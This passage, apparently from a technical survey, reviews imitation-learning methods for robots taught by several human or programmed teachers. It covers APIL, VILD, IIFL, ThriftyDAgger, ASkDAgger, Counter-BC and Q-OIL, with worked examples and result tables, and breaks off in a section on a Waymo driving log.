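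This calculation requires much more computation with several teachers, because each model's prediction is an average over them. The paper approximated that average by sampling teachers from the learner's own estimate of who would answer. With only five samples, one model might appear to predict 40% left turns and another 80% by chance, and this difference looks like the learner's ignorance. In a simple grid task with two disagreeing teachers, the estimate of ignorance from five samples rose during training, when it should have fallen. With 50 samples it fell, but each estimate used ten models, so the policy had to be evaluated 500 times for each state.

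The paper's own method, APIL (Active Performance-Based Imitation Learning), asks for help when it predicts that the learner will not make progress. Each answer from a teacher includes an action, the teacher's identity and the current distance to the goal. After every training attempt, APIL does the following:

1. Mark a state "continue" if the learner later finished close enough to the goal, or at least halved its distance between two later measurements.
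2. Mark every other state "ask".
3. Train a separate policy to predict these marks, and let it decide when to ask on the next attempt.

Suppose "close enough" means 3 metres, and the learner is measured at 12 metres from the goal, then 5, then 4 at the end. The rule marks states up to the 12-metre measurement "continue". It marks later states "ask", because moving from 5 metres to 4 does not halve the distance. Disagreement between A and B causes no extra queries, since both routes lead to progress.

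The experiments used four kinds of programmed teacher: a consistent one, one that chose at random among acceptable actions, a pair of identical random ones, and a pair of consistent ones with different preferences. On the five-by-five grid, the learner could only move right or down, so every route reached the far corner in eight steps and the best number of queries was zero. APIL was the only method tested that learned to make no queries with all four kinds of teacher. A rule based on within-teacher variation failed with the random teachers, and one based on between-teacher variation failed with the pair that had different preferences.

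In the harder task of following directions through photographed houses, the learner succeeded if it stopped within 3 metres of the goal. The experimenters tuned the competing methods to ask about as often as APIL when the teacher was consistent, then kept those settings fixed. Each cell gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, then the percentage of steps on which the learner asked.

| Method | Consistent teacher | Random teacher | Two identical random teachers | Two with different preferences |
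|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 35.2 / 100 | 35.1 / 100 | 32.8 / 100 | 34.5 / 100 |
| Asks when total uncertainty is high | 29.6 / 27.1 | 29.8 / 39.0 | 32.2 / 38.4 | 33.8 / 34.5 |
| Asks when it predicts an error | 34.2 / 29.0 | 34.9 / 31.1 | 33.1 / 30.9 | 31.0 / 32.2 |
| APIL | 35.2 / 27.8 | 34.6 / 29.6 | 36.9 / 29.7 | 35.7 / 29.6 |

When the teachers varied, APIL's query rate rose by less than 2 percentage points, while the rate for total uncertainty rose by up to 12. The success rates are weaker evidence. Two identical random teachers behave exactly like one, so the middle columns should differ only by chance and the effect of giving the teachers separate names. But DAgger's success rate is 2.3 points lower with two teachers and APIL's is 2.3 points higher, so gaps of that size between methods mean little. Each method's query rate differs by less than a point between those columns, so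 the finding that APIL asks less often is more secure.

The variation in this test was mild, since an acceptable move had to point within 60 degrees of the correct one and each state had only 1.6 options on average. APIL also requires the learner's distance from the goal. The paper says this can be difficult to estimate in practice and leaves tests with inaccurate distances to future work.

### Teachers of unequal skill

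APIL's programmed teachers differed in taste, but people also differ in ability. Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019), in *VILD*, assume that all teachers intend the same good actions and carry them out with different precision:

recorded action = intended action + noise, with noise drawn from N(0, C_k).

The covariance C_k describes how widely teacher k's actions scatter around the intended action. It is small for an expert and large for an amateur.

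Suppose two drivers aim for the same steering angle, one with a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the other with 10. The plain average of one recording from each has a variance of (4 + 100)/4 = 26. Weighting each recording by the inverse of its driver's variance gives the better driver 25 times as much weight and reduces the variance to 3.8. VILD estimates these variances from how far each driver's actions fall from the pattern they all share. It requires a record of who supplied each recording, but no ratings of the drivers' skill.

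VILD learns each teacher's covariance and a reward function that rates the intended actions highly, rather than averaging actions directly. It trains a policy in a simulator to maximise that reward, which avoids the compounding errors of behaviour cloning. An optional step, importance sampling, trains the reward function more often on data from teachers whose estimated noise is low.

The tests used ten programmed teachers on four simulated bodies. Each teacher copied the actions of a well-trained program and added its own level of Gaussian noise. With importance sampling, VILD earned an average reward of 4,559 on a running cheetah, compared with 1,244 for the best earlier method. The figures were 3,719 and 1,417 on a four-legged ant, and 3,470 and 1,795 on a two-legged walker. On a humanoid, VILD scored 3,781 with importance sampling and 4,840 without it, while the best earlier method scored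 4,274. VILD also ranked the ten teachers correctly by skill, and its estimates of their noise were fairly accurate except for the least skilled.

Those results depend on the noise model. Tangkaratt and colleagues also tested noise that grew with the size of the movement and changed over time, as it does in human motor control. With this noise, VILD's average reward without importance sampling fell on all four bodies, for example from 2,132 to 1,244 on the walker. When VILD used importance sampling, its average reward fell by about a tenth or less on three bodies and rose on the humanoid.

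*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) tested VILD under a more serious mismatch, using poor demonstrations recorded from partly trained programs with no added noise. VILD performed badly even when only 1,000 of these samples were mixed with 10,000 expert samples. It did much better on the ant task when the poor samples were expert actions with Gaussian noise added, even though there were 7,500 of them.

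They suggest that a partly trained program may repeat the same bad action, which VILD then wrongly rates as skilled because the program's actions vary little. By the same reasoning, VILD would rate a driver who always brakes 10 metres too late as more expert than one who brakes at the right point on average but varies by 2 metres. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

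RIL-Co assumes that more than half the samples come from experts, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the noise and does not estimate anyone's skill. A classifier learns to separate the demonstrations from poor behaviour, and the learner is rewarded for behaviour that the classifier groups with the demonstrations. The classifier uses a symmetric loss, which means that the penalties for labelling a sample good and for labelling it bad always add up to the same constant.

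To see why that helps, suppose 60% of the demonstration samples are expert and 40% are poor, and the classifier compares them with a separate set of poor samples. The poor samples among the demonstrations then add only a constant, so the total loss is 0.6 times the loss on uncontaminated data plus that constant. The same classifier is therefore best with or without the contamination. In practice nobody has labelled the poor samples, so RIL-Co trains two classifiers, each picking out likely poor samples for the other.

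RIL-Co gave the best results when about 20% to 40% of the samples were poor, though an earlier method tended to do better when all the samples were expert. RIL-Co would be a bad choice for a traffic simulator because it is designed to discard what the minority does, so if most drivers brake late, it would learn to brake late too.

### Policies with several modes

A learner can estimate every teacher's skill correctly and still steer into an obstacle if its policy has only one peak. One remedy is to build the policy from several normal distributions, but the engineer then has to decide how many, usually without knowing how many modes the teachers have. Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL* (short for Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning), avoid that choice by using an energy function. This is a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs one number, E(s, a), which is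 lower for actions that suit the state. It defines the policy

π(a | s) = e^(−E(s, a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If left and right each have an energy of 0 and driving straight ahead has an energy of 5, the policy goes left or right with a probability of about 0.498 each and straight ahead with a probability of 0.003. Training lowers the energy of each recorded action relative to randomly generated alternatives. To act, the robot searches for an action with low energy.

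Energy functions cause a problem for methods such as EnsembleDAgger, which estimate uncertainty from the variance in the actions of several copies of the policy. If two copies have both learned that −10 and +10 degrees are good, one may pick −10 and the other +10. The variance is then 100, and the robot calls for help even though neither copy is uncertain.

IIFL therefore compares the copies' whole distributions. It trains two, each on a different random resampling of the data, and calculates the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences:

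J = average under π₁ of (E₂ − E₁) + average under π₂ of (E₁ − E₂).

Two copies that both split evenly between left and right have a divergence of zero. If one goes left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, as might happen in a state unlike any in the recordings, the divergence is 3.5. The totals Z₁ and Z₂ are hard to compute, but they appear in the two KL terms with opposite signs and cancel. The measure can still miss a state where both copies make the same wrong guess.

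An experiment in a small maze shows what each part of IIFL contributes. A programmed teacher gave 100 demonstrations, going above or below a large obstacle with equal probability. In 100 trials with a wind that was absent from the demonstrations, behaviour cloning never got past the fork because it averaged the two directions. Behaviour cloning with an energy function got past the fork but never recovered from the wind. IIFL, which had also learned from a teacher's help in the wind, reached the goal every time.

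The larger simulations had 100 robots and ten programmed supervisors. In three of the four tasks, the supervisors all used the same method, and IIFL matched or beat the alternatives on almost every measure. In the fourth, a robot arm stacks one cube on another, and the supervisors were split into four groups that each grasped the cube by a different face. The experimenters also froze the robots' policies in this task, so it tests whether robots ask for help at the right moments but not whether they learn from it.

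In a physical trial, four robot arms pushed small cubes round an obstacle under two human supervisors. When both routes were equally long, one supervisor always pushed them clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The table gives the average number of successes over three runs.

| Method | Energy function | Asks for help | Cube stacking, simulated | Cube pushing, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | no | no | 0.3 | 2.0 |
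| Cloning with an energy function | yes | no | 0.0 | 20.3 |
| Earlier fleet method | no | yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| IIFL | yes | yes | 26.7 | 36.3 |

In the physical trial, the energy function made more difference than asking for help. In the stacking task, the energy function was useless without help, and the help had to go to the right robots: a version of IIFL that assigned supervisors to robots at random stacked no cubes. IIFL did not reduce collisions in the physical trial, where people had to reset a robot 37.0 times per run on average, compared with 35.3 for cloning with an energy function.

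The two people in that trial were following a rule, so their disagreement was nearly as artificial as that between simulated teachers. Datta and colleagues also assume that every supervisor is close to optimal, which excludes the amateurs that VILD is designed to detect. With energy functions, choosing an action took 82 times as long as with an ordinary network, and estimating uncertainty took 340 times as long.

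Diffusion policies can also represent several modes. They start from a random action and remove the randomness in small steps. According to *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), Diff-DAgger, an interactive method for these policies, estimates uncertainty from the policy's training loss. This loss should be low for any action close to the recorded ones, whichever side a teacher chose, so it could avoid false alarms like those that occur when uncertainty is measured by the variance between several copies of a policy.

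### Choosing when to ask

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) came before both IIFL and Diff-DAgger, and later work still uses it for comparison. A robot may need help even in a familiar state if the task there demands precision, such as threading a ring over a peg, so the method tests for both novelty and risk. It measures novelty by the variance among copies of the policy, and risk as 1 minus the estimated chance of reaching the goal, with later successes counting for slightly less.

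The engineer chooses only a budget, which determines the thresholds for these tests. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the level that 1% of the states visited so far have exceeded. The robot takes back control once its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median.

In the main test, a human teacher controlled a simulated robot from a keyboard. After training, ThriftyDAgger put the ring on the peg without help in 73 of 100 attempts. HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to take over, succeeded in 57, and behaviour cloning in 24. The person took over less often with ThriftyDAgger than with HG-DAgger (an average of 0.88 times per successful training attempt, against 1.49) but performed more than twice as many actions in total (43.6 against 20.3). Some of ThriftyDAgger's advantage over HG-DAgger may therefore come from extra human data, but probably not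 all of it, because a version without the novelty test used 35.1 human actions and succeeded only 49 times. In a further study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. They completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, against 5.1 with the best earlier method that also let the robots decide when to ask for help.

Disagreement between teachers would interfere with the novelty test. If each copy of the policy predicts an average action, the variance among copies is roughly the variance of the recorded actions divided by the number of recordings. For the two drivers who steer at −10 and +10 degrees, the total variance is 104, so it takes about 260 recordings to reduce the variance among copies to 0.4. For one driver with a variance of 4, it takes ten. With enough recordings, the copies agree, but the action they agree on is driving straight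 at the obstacle. The risk test could still detect this because, like APIL's progress rule, it depends on results. The rule for taking back control has a similar weakness, because a robot that intends to go left would leave a person who is going right in control for longer than necessary.

In ASkDAgger, the method proposed by Luijkx and colleagues, the robot queries the teacher by showing what it plans to do, whereas earlier methods hand over control. If the teacher accepts the plan, the robot carries it out and stores it as a demonstration. If the robot was told to pick up a red bolt but plans to pick up a yellow one, the teacher can relabel the plan as a correct response to "pick up the yellow bolt", then show the right action for the red one. Asking for approval works best for decisions such as where to grasp, because a teacher can't approve dozens of small movements a second.

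The teacher's verdicts also show how well uncertainty predicts failure, and ASkDAgger uses this relationship to set its threshold. The engineer might set a target sensitivity of 90%, meaning that the robot should query 90% of the plans that would have failed. Because nobody checks the plans the robot does not show, ASkDAgger queries some plans at random, fits a curve that relates uncertainty to failure, and uses the curve to estimate the missing verdicts. If the threshold catches a share x of the failures and the robot queries the rest with a probability of 0.2, the overall sensitivity is x + 0.2(1 − x), so a target of 0.9 requires x = 0.875.

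The threshold tracked its target closely in a test on images of handwritten digits, where the data set's labels stood in for the teacher. The experimenters tried nine targets between 10% and 90%, with ten repetitions of each. On four simulated pick-and-place tasks, ASkDAgger performed at least as well as ThriftyDAgger and SafeDAgger, and needed fewer demonstrations by the teacher. Its advantage was clearest for commands that named objects absent from the training commands. The experimenters had placed some of these objects in the training scenes as distractions, which favours relabelling because a robot that reached for one by mistake could gain a relabelled demonstration. In a physical test with 3D-printed engine parts, most of the later demonstrations came from plans that the teacher had accepted.

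Accepting plans saves effort, but the demonstrations then record what the teacher tolerates rather than what the teacher would do. Suppose the teacher would pass on either side equally often and accepts any safe plan. If the robot plans to go left 80% of the time, 80% of the stored demonstrations will go left, and further queries will not correct this. Luijkx and colleagues leave the study of teachers who differ or make mistakes to future work.

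### What the programs leave out

When researchers simulate a teacher, they also choose how its behaviour varies. APIL's random teacher chose among acceptable moves with equal probability. Each group of IIFL's cube stackers had one preferred grasp. VILD's teachers mostly added fresh noise at every step. Such noise tends to average out over many steps, unlike a constant bias, such as that of a driver who steers 2 degrees too far left all day.

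VILD performed well or badly depending on which programs produced the poor demonstrations. Researchers who had tried only Gaussian noise would not have seen it fail. Experiments with programmed teachers can therefore show that a method works if people vary in a particular way, but recordings of people are needed to find out whether people vary that way.

Experiments with simulated teachers are well suited to testing whether a method recovers a known distribution, but they often don't test this. The APIL experiments compared the learner's estimates of variation with what each program should produce, and the VILD experiments compared estimated noise with true noise. But the fleet experiments mainly measured completed tasks and the human effort they took. They show that IIFL's robots pushed more cubes to the goal, but not whether they went clockwise as often as their supervisors did.

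## Experiments with human teachers

DAgger assumes that people can say what a robot should have done about as well as they could do it themselves. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested this with ten Berkeley students who knew some robotics. The students taught a robot arm to push one of four objects clear of the others. The arm could only rotate and extend.

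Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller to train two robots. They then gave 40 more demonstrations for one robot and, for the other, labelled 40 of its own attempts in two rounds, as in DAgger. To label an attempt, they watched a half-speed video of it and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved. The robots trained only on demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of tests, and those trained partly on labels in about 40%.

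Laskey and colleagues suggest two causes. Half-trained robots got into positions that required complicated recoveries, such as backing up, which are harder to learn. The students also had trouble labelling. In a follow-up, five participants gave five demonstrations each, then tried to reproduce their own movements with the labelling tool. The correlation between labels and movements was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension, so they had 36% and 5% of their variation in common. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary within-teacher variation, because nobody checked how closely people repeat their own movements when they use the controller twice.

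Random mistakes alone probably don't explain the gap between the robots. In simulated grid worlds, Laskey and colleagues used a program as the teacher and made 30% of its labels random. With a flexible learner, DAgger still worked as well as learning from demonstrations, because the errors averaged out. People who label a video never see what their suggested actions would have led to, so they may repeatedly misjudge in the same direction. Later methods let the teacher take control and watch the robot respond, so the gap is evidence against labelling after the fact more than against interaction in general.

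### When people take over

*Q-OIL* reports a study of interventions in which eight people familiar with operating robots supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks by trial and error. They could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps.

To measure progress, the researchers trained a reference policy with rewards and used it to estimate the value of each state. The reward for success is 1, and each step before it reduces the value by 1%. A state 50 steps from the goal therefore has a value of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

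RLIF assumes that people react to single bad actions. If so, the robot's actions should have been worse than usual at the moments when people took over. In fact they were about as good, relative to the best available action, as at other times. What differed was the robot's progress over the preceding steps, which was lower before takeovers for all eight participants. The researchers built this into a model of when people step in:

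Pr(takeover) = α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

V(s_t) is the value of the current state, and V(s_{t−k}) is the value k steps earlier. The best predictions came from k = 9 and δ = −0.158, with α at about 0.6. Because δ is negative, this version of the model responds only when the robot has moved farther from the goal, so a standstill is not enough. If the robot was 50 steps from the goal nine steps ago, it must now be more than about 80 steps away to trigger a response.

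The model based on recent progress predicts individual interventions poorly, though better than the two alternatives. On held-out human data, it flagged 61% of interventions, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were interventions. A model based on the quality of single actions flagged 45% of interventions, and 11% of its flags were correct. Random interventions at the human rate scored 8% on both measures.

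It did much better at predicting which learning methods would work with people. In a separate trial, four people supervised six methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by their final success rates. When they repeated the training with simulated takeovers, the progress model gave exactly the same ranking. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

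where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Here every d was zero, so ρ was 1.

A random ordering of six methods would match perfectly only once in 720 tries on average, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the test was easier than the number of methods suggests. One method was Q-OIL's own, another was the same method without one of its parts, and a third was equivalent to Q-OIL with its main feature switched off. Two others, HIL and RLIF, failed to learn in the time allowed, so the order of those two means little. With a different group of four people, two neighbouring methods might easily have changed places, which would have reduced ρ to 0.94. The result supports using the model to screen methods before a trial with people, but not using it in place of the trial.

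The finding about progress is based on eight people, however many steps they recorded. If eight people drawn at random all show a pattern, an analyst can be 95% confident that at least 69% of the population shows it, since 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. Three people in ten might still take over for other reasons. These eight were also not a random sample, because all had experience with robots. According to the study, participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers also told them to do this, the finding partly reflects the instructions.

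### Expectations and timing

In MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık use a probit model in which people compare their intended action with what they expect the robot to do. They tested it with ten people, who supervised a physical robot arm as it tried to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. The participants first watched three attempts to learn what to expect, then intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or always predicting no intervention.

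This does not show which model is better, because the *Q-OIL* trials did not include the probit model and the two studies used different tasks and people. The models may also be compatible. Someone who has watched a robot do steadily worse for several seconds will probably expect it to continue, and the probit model would then predict a takeover as well. The model could capture this only if its estimate of the person's expectations depended on what the robot did earlier. Korkmaz and Bıyık did this to a small extent in some of their simulations by including the three previous time steps in the state.

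MILE also learned quickly, but its simulated tests favoured it because the programmed teacher used MILE's own rule to decide when to intervene. A physical test with a real person is better evidence. After four rounds of three attempts each, the robot succeeded 80% of the time with MILE, while the other imitation methods improved little.

The timing of a takeover can also help a robot work out what the person wants. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* trains a network to predict when people will correct a robot arm, using features such as the arm's distance from the goal and how directly it is heading there. Bayes' rule then converts these predictions into a probability for each possible goal. Suppose a person who wanted the left-hand cup would take over at this moment with probability 0.3, and one who wanted the right-hand cup with probability 0.1. If both cups were equally likely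 beforehand, a takeover now makes the left-hand cup three times as likely as the right-hand one.

In the paper's experiments, timing improved the robot's early guesses about the goal, which were based on the first movement of a correction. Timing added little once the person had finished and the robot knew where they had let go.

An earlier study by the same research group found that people step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. A learner that treats every takeover as a sign of failure could therefore misinterpret takeovers more often as the robot improves.

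### How good the corrections are

After taking over, people often did little to help. *Q-OIL* scores an action by dividing the number of steps to the goal after that action by the number after the best action. If an action leaves the robot 30 steps away when the best would leave it 10, the score is 3. Interventions averaged 3.16 and full demonstrations averaged 1.91. During 83% of interventions the robot advanced more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and 30% of them left it further from the goal than when the person took over.

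The human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The lowest rate was close to chance.

These figures probably understate people's skill. People take over when the robot is in trouble, whereas a demonstration starts from an ordinary position, so the two scores come from different situations. The score also exaggerates delays near the goal. An action that wastes four steps scores 3 if the goal was two steps away, but only 1.04 if it was 100 steps away.

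Some of the apparent errors may be different ways of doing the task. The fully trained robots and the humans both succeeded about 70–80% of the time but preferred different actions. The researchers attribute this difference to alternatives such as grasping an object from the left or the right. The researchers' value estimates came from a single reference policy and are probably less reliable for grasps that policy seldom tried.

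### Adding a second teacher

Collecting data from more people to compensate for one person's unreliable corrections can make the policy worse. In 2021, Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues released robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks and human recordings. It includes demonstrations from six people, two of whom its creators graded as better operators, two as okay and two as worse. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) recounts that policies trained on robomimic data from one proficient person did better than policies trained on a much larger mixture.

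That comparison varies both skill and style, because the mixture includes less skilled people and a wider range of styles. Gandhi and colleagues come closer to separating these two factors. They started with 50 demonstrations of one person placing a square nut on a peg, then added 50 from one of four operators. Operator 1 had supplied the first 50, Operator 2 was the other "better" operator, and the other two were "okay".

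| Source of the extra demonstrations | Success, all data (%) | Success after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | – |
| Operator 1 | 54.3 | 61.0 |
| Operator 2 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Operator 3 | 37.3 | 42.7 |
| Operator 4 | 27.3 | 37.3 |

Fifty more demonstrations from the same person added 15.6 percentage points, while 50 from someone else with the same grade added 1.6. This suggests that consistency matters as well as skill. On a similar task with a round nut, one person reached the nut by moving across and then down, and another by moving down and then across. Both routes work, but a policy that starts on one and switches to the other may fail.

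A policy with two peaks did not solve the problem. When Gandhi and colleagues added Operator 4's demonstrations, its success rate on the square nut fell from 23.3% to 10.0%. Such a policy can represent both actions at each step, but it can still switch from one person's approach to another's between steps.

The filtered results in the table come from a measure of compatibility. Gandhi and colleagues train five copies of a policy on the first person's demonstrations, and treat a state as familiar if the copies propose similar actions there. For each new state s and action a, the score is

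M = 1 − min( (π(s) − a)²/λ, 1 ) in a familiar state, and M = 1 in an unfamiliar one.

Here π(s) is the action the existing policy would take, and λ sets how much disagreement is acceptable. In the square-nut task λ was 0.4, so a squared difference of 0.1 gave a score of 0.75, and one of 0.4 or more gave zero. The filter removes incompatible actions but keeps all actions in unfamiliar states, where any example might be useful.

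Filtering helped with every operator in this task. In a harder task, placing a hammer in a drawer, the worst operator's data reduced success from 24.7% to 4.0% with or without the filter.

### Asking people to teach the same way

As a second remedy, Gandhi and colleagues guided new teachers while they taught. A newcomer first watches five attempts in the existing style, then gives a demonstration while an indicator shows green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of the steps score zero, the system rejects the demonstration and replays its three worst stretches alongside a similar demonstration by the first teacher.

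| Task | Participants | Starting policy (%) | Unguided data added (%) | Unguided, then filtered (%) | Guided data added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut, simulated | 16 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
| Hammer, simulated | 4 | 24.7 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 31.8 |
| Serving a fried egg, physical | 4 | 60.0 | 30.0 | – | 85.0 |

In the egg task, the first teacher tilted the pan forwards over the plate, while some newcomers tilted it sideways. A policy trained on both styles moved sideways and forwards before failing, like the car that steers between two good routes.

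The round-nut result is the most trustworthy because Gandhi and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two conditions. The gap of 6.1 points is about 2.4 times its standard error across participants, so it is probably real, though small. In the other two tasks, everyone taught without guidance first, so some of the larger gains in those tasks may have come from practice.

In the most relevant test for interactive learning, which was small, four people supervised the round-nut robot and took over when it needed help. Guidance produced a better policy for three of them, but the average success rate was about 26% with or without it. Every policy beat the starting one. Gandhi and colleagues note that this robot needed help only at a few critical moments, such as picking up the nut. People's styles may conflict less in such short interventions than in whole demonstrations.

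Guided demonstrations also stop being samples of ordinary behaviour, because the system has asked people to copy someone else.

### Guessing what the teacher meant

A different approach leaves people to teach as they like and tries to correct the recordings afterwards. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that every teacher has the same intended policy in mind and that each recorded action equals the intended one plus an error. Their method, Counter-BC, looks for a simple policy that stays close to the recordings without having to reproduce any of them exactly:

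1. For each recorded action, pick a set of alternatives within a distance Δ of it.
2. Calculate the current policy's probability for each alternative, and rescale these probabilities so that they sum to 1 within the set.
3. Adjust the policy to reduce the sum of −p̂(a′) ln π(a′ | s) over all the alternatives a′, where p̂ is the rescaled probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends.

Alternatives that the policy already favours get more weight, so training makes the policy more certain of them, but the loss is high if it prefers actions outside the set. Suppose a driver steers at 8, 12, 9 and 11 degrees in four nearly identical states. With Δ = 3, any angle from 9 to 11 is within 3 degrees of all four recorded angles, so the policy can choose 10 every time. With Δ = 0, the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning, and a flexible network may learn to imitate the small variations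 in the driver's steering.

Sagheb and Losey recruited 20 people to teach three simulated tasks and then play air hockey by steering a robot arm with a joystick. They recorded two minutes of air hockey from each person, including some missed pucks. The robots learned from 10 to 160 seconds' worth of moments picked at random from everyone's play. Over 50 rounds of training, Counter-BC hit the puck more often on average than behaviour cloning and two methods designed for imperfect teachers. On robomimic's mixed-skill recordings of a can-sorting task, Counter-BC's success rate was 21% higher than behaviour cloning's in relative terms, and 11% higher than the best alternative's.

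The comparison disadvantaged one rival method, which weights data by the teacher's estimated expertise. Its original version, like VILD, needs to know who gave each demonstration, and Sagheb and Losey withheld this information. All 50 rounds also drew on the same 20 people, so the small p-values show that Counter-BC learned more from these recordings, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so with a new group of teachers.

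The method depends on a suitable Δ. As Sagheb and Losey increased it, performance improved at first and then fell, sometimes below that of behaviour cloning. They suggest values between 0.2 and 0.5 after scaling the actions, with larger values for less skilled teachers. They do not yet have a way to choose Δ from the data.

Counter-BC also handles irregular errors better than consistent ones. It can smooth out a wobble, but if every driver steers 2 degrees too far left, a policy that does the same is already simple and close to the recordings, so nothing in training pushes it to change.

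Counter-BC has a more serious problem when there are two valid ways of acting. Sagheb and Losey expect it to keep only one, for example by always passing an obstacle on the right, but the result could be worse. If two drivers steer at −10 and +10 degrees and Δ is 10 or more, driving straight ahead counts as something both might have meant, so a policy that confidently hits the obstacle is consistent with every recording.

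### Treating corrections as hints

The learning method in *Q-OIL* is based on the finding that many corrections are poor. The robot learns by trial and error from a reward for success, and earns a small bonus b for each action a person takes during an intervention. The bonus encourages the robot to try what people did, but it can abandon a human action that does not lead to success.

A bonus of this kind can easily teach a robot to make mistakes so that a person will correct it. Methods that learn by trial and error often use a critic, a network that estimates the total reward to expect after each action. If a robot makes a mistake and a person then corrects it for 20 steps, an ordinary critic adds the bonuses from those steps to the value of the mistake. With b = 0.025 and the usual 1% reduction per step, the critic overvalues the mistake by about 0.45, nearly half the reward for success.

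Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics towards different targets:

task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′),

optimistic critic: r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward for the current step, γ is the discount factor, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and the bonus b is zero unless a person is in control. The policy follows the optimistic critic. Both critics use the task critic to value later steps, so a bonus raises the value of the person's action but not of the mistake before it. Close to the goal, a bonus of 0.025 is worth about as much as finishing two or three steps sooner, so it is too small to offset a much longer delay caused by a correction. A weak behaviour-cloning term also pulls the policy towards the person's actions.

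In simulations with programmed takeovers, the two-critic version worked well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a single critic failed when the bonus was large. Q-OIL's advantage depended on the quality of the corrections. It was largest when the programmed teacher succeeded at the task only about half the time. When the teacher always succeeded, most methods learned well and HG-DAgger was competitive.

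In the trial with four people and two simulated tasks, Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. One person then supervised a physical robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. The paper reports success rates 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained two-armed robot and compared it with a version without the bonus. On the first task, putting a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts and the other version in none. The person was in control for 18.1% of the training steps with Q-OIL and 25.2% without the bonus. On the second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the success rate was 70% with Q-OIL and 30% without the bonus, but each version had only ten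 attempts, so a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

Q-OIL needs a reliable success signal and does not estimate how people behave. As the robot improves, people intervene less often, so the bonus has less influence and the robot ends up with whatever behaviour earns the reward.

### When the unusual action is not a mistake

Suppose that eight in ten teachers pass an obstacle on the right, two pass on the left, and both routes are equally safe. If the first teacher passes on the right, the compatibility filter will remove the left turns once its policy is confident, and guided collection will prompt the two who pass on the left to change. If the first teacher passes on the left, the filter will instead remove the right turns, which most of the teachers make.

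Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach takes the first teacher's preferences as the standard, and intend it for tasks where the choice of method does not matter.

The compatibility score cannot separate a bad action from a good but unusual one, because it measures only distance from the existing policy, not whether the attempt succeeded. An engineer can better distinguish the two by recording the outcome and the teacher's name for each attempt. Passing on the left is probably a valid mode if one person does it repeatedly and gets through safely, but more likely an error if several people each do it once and then hit something. Training a separate policy on each newcomer's demonstrations is another check, which in the square-nut task would help show whether Operator 4 was a poor teacher or just a different one.

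These checks work only if the sample includes someone from the minority. If one person in five passes on the left, a study with four randomly chosen teachers has a 41% chance of including none of them. A study needs at least 14 teachers to bring that chance below 5%.

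## Records of human behaviour from systems in use

If one chess player in a thousand has a certain habit, a study with a dozen teachers will almost certainly miss it. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lichess, an open-source chess website, has 11 million players, so about 11,000 of them would have the habit.

The people recorded by systems in use were playing or driving anyway, and did not volunteer to teach a machine. Most of these records are fixed logs. They contain only what people did in situations that people reached, and a learner cannot ask those people anything. Interactive data from systems in use are harder to find. The main example here comes from robots that operators correct while the robots are working, so the robots' behaviour determines what the operators respond to.

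### Rare dangers in a driving log

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the self-driving car company Waymo, used a fixed log of more than 100,000 miles of human driving, collected by a fleet in San Francisco. They divided the log into 10-second segments, with 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing. The paper describes the driving as expert but does not say how many people drove, so readers cannot judge how well the log represents drivers in general.

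To find dangerous segments, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether Waymo's planning software would have a collision or near miss if it drove the segment again in simulation. The classifier learned from 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative examples labelled by people. The researchers use its scores as a stand-in for rarity, although a segment that is hard for the software may be routine for a person.

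They compared four learners. Behaviour cloning used only the log, while MGAIL, another imitation method, also practised in a simulator. SAC learned by trial and error from rewards, without copying recorded actions. BC-SAC combined imitation and rewards by maximising

expected total reward + λ × average of ln π(a | s) over the recorded actions,

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward only penalised coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. Where the log has many similar examples, both terms guide the learner. In unfamiliar states it relies mostly on the reward.

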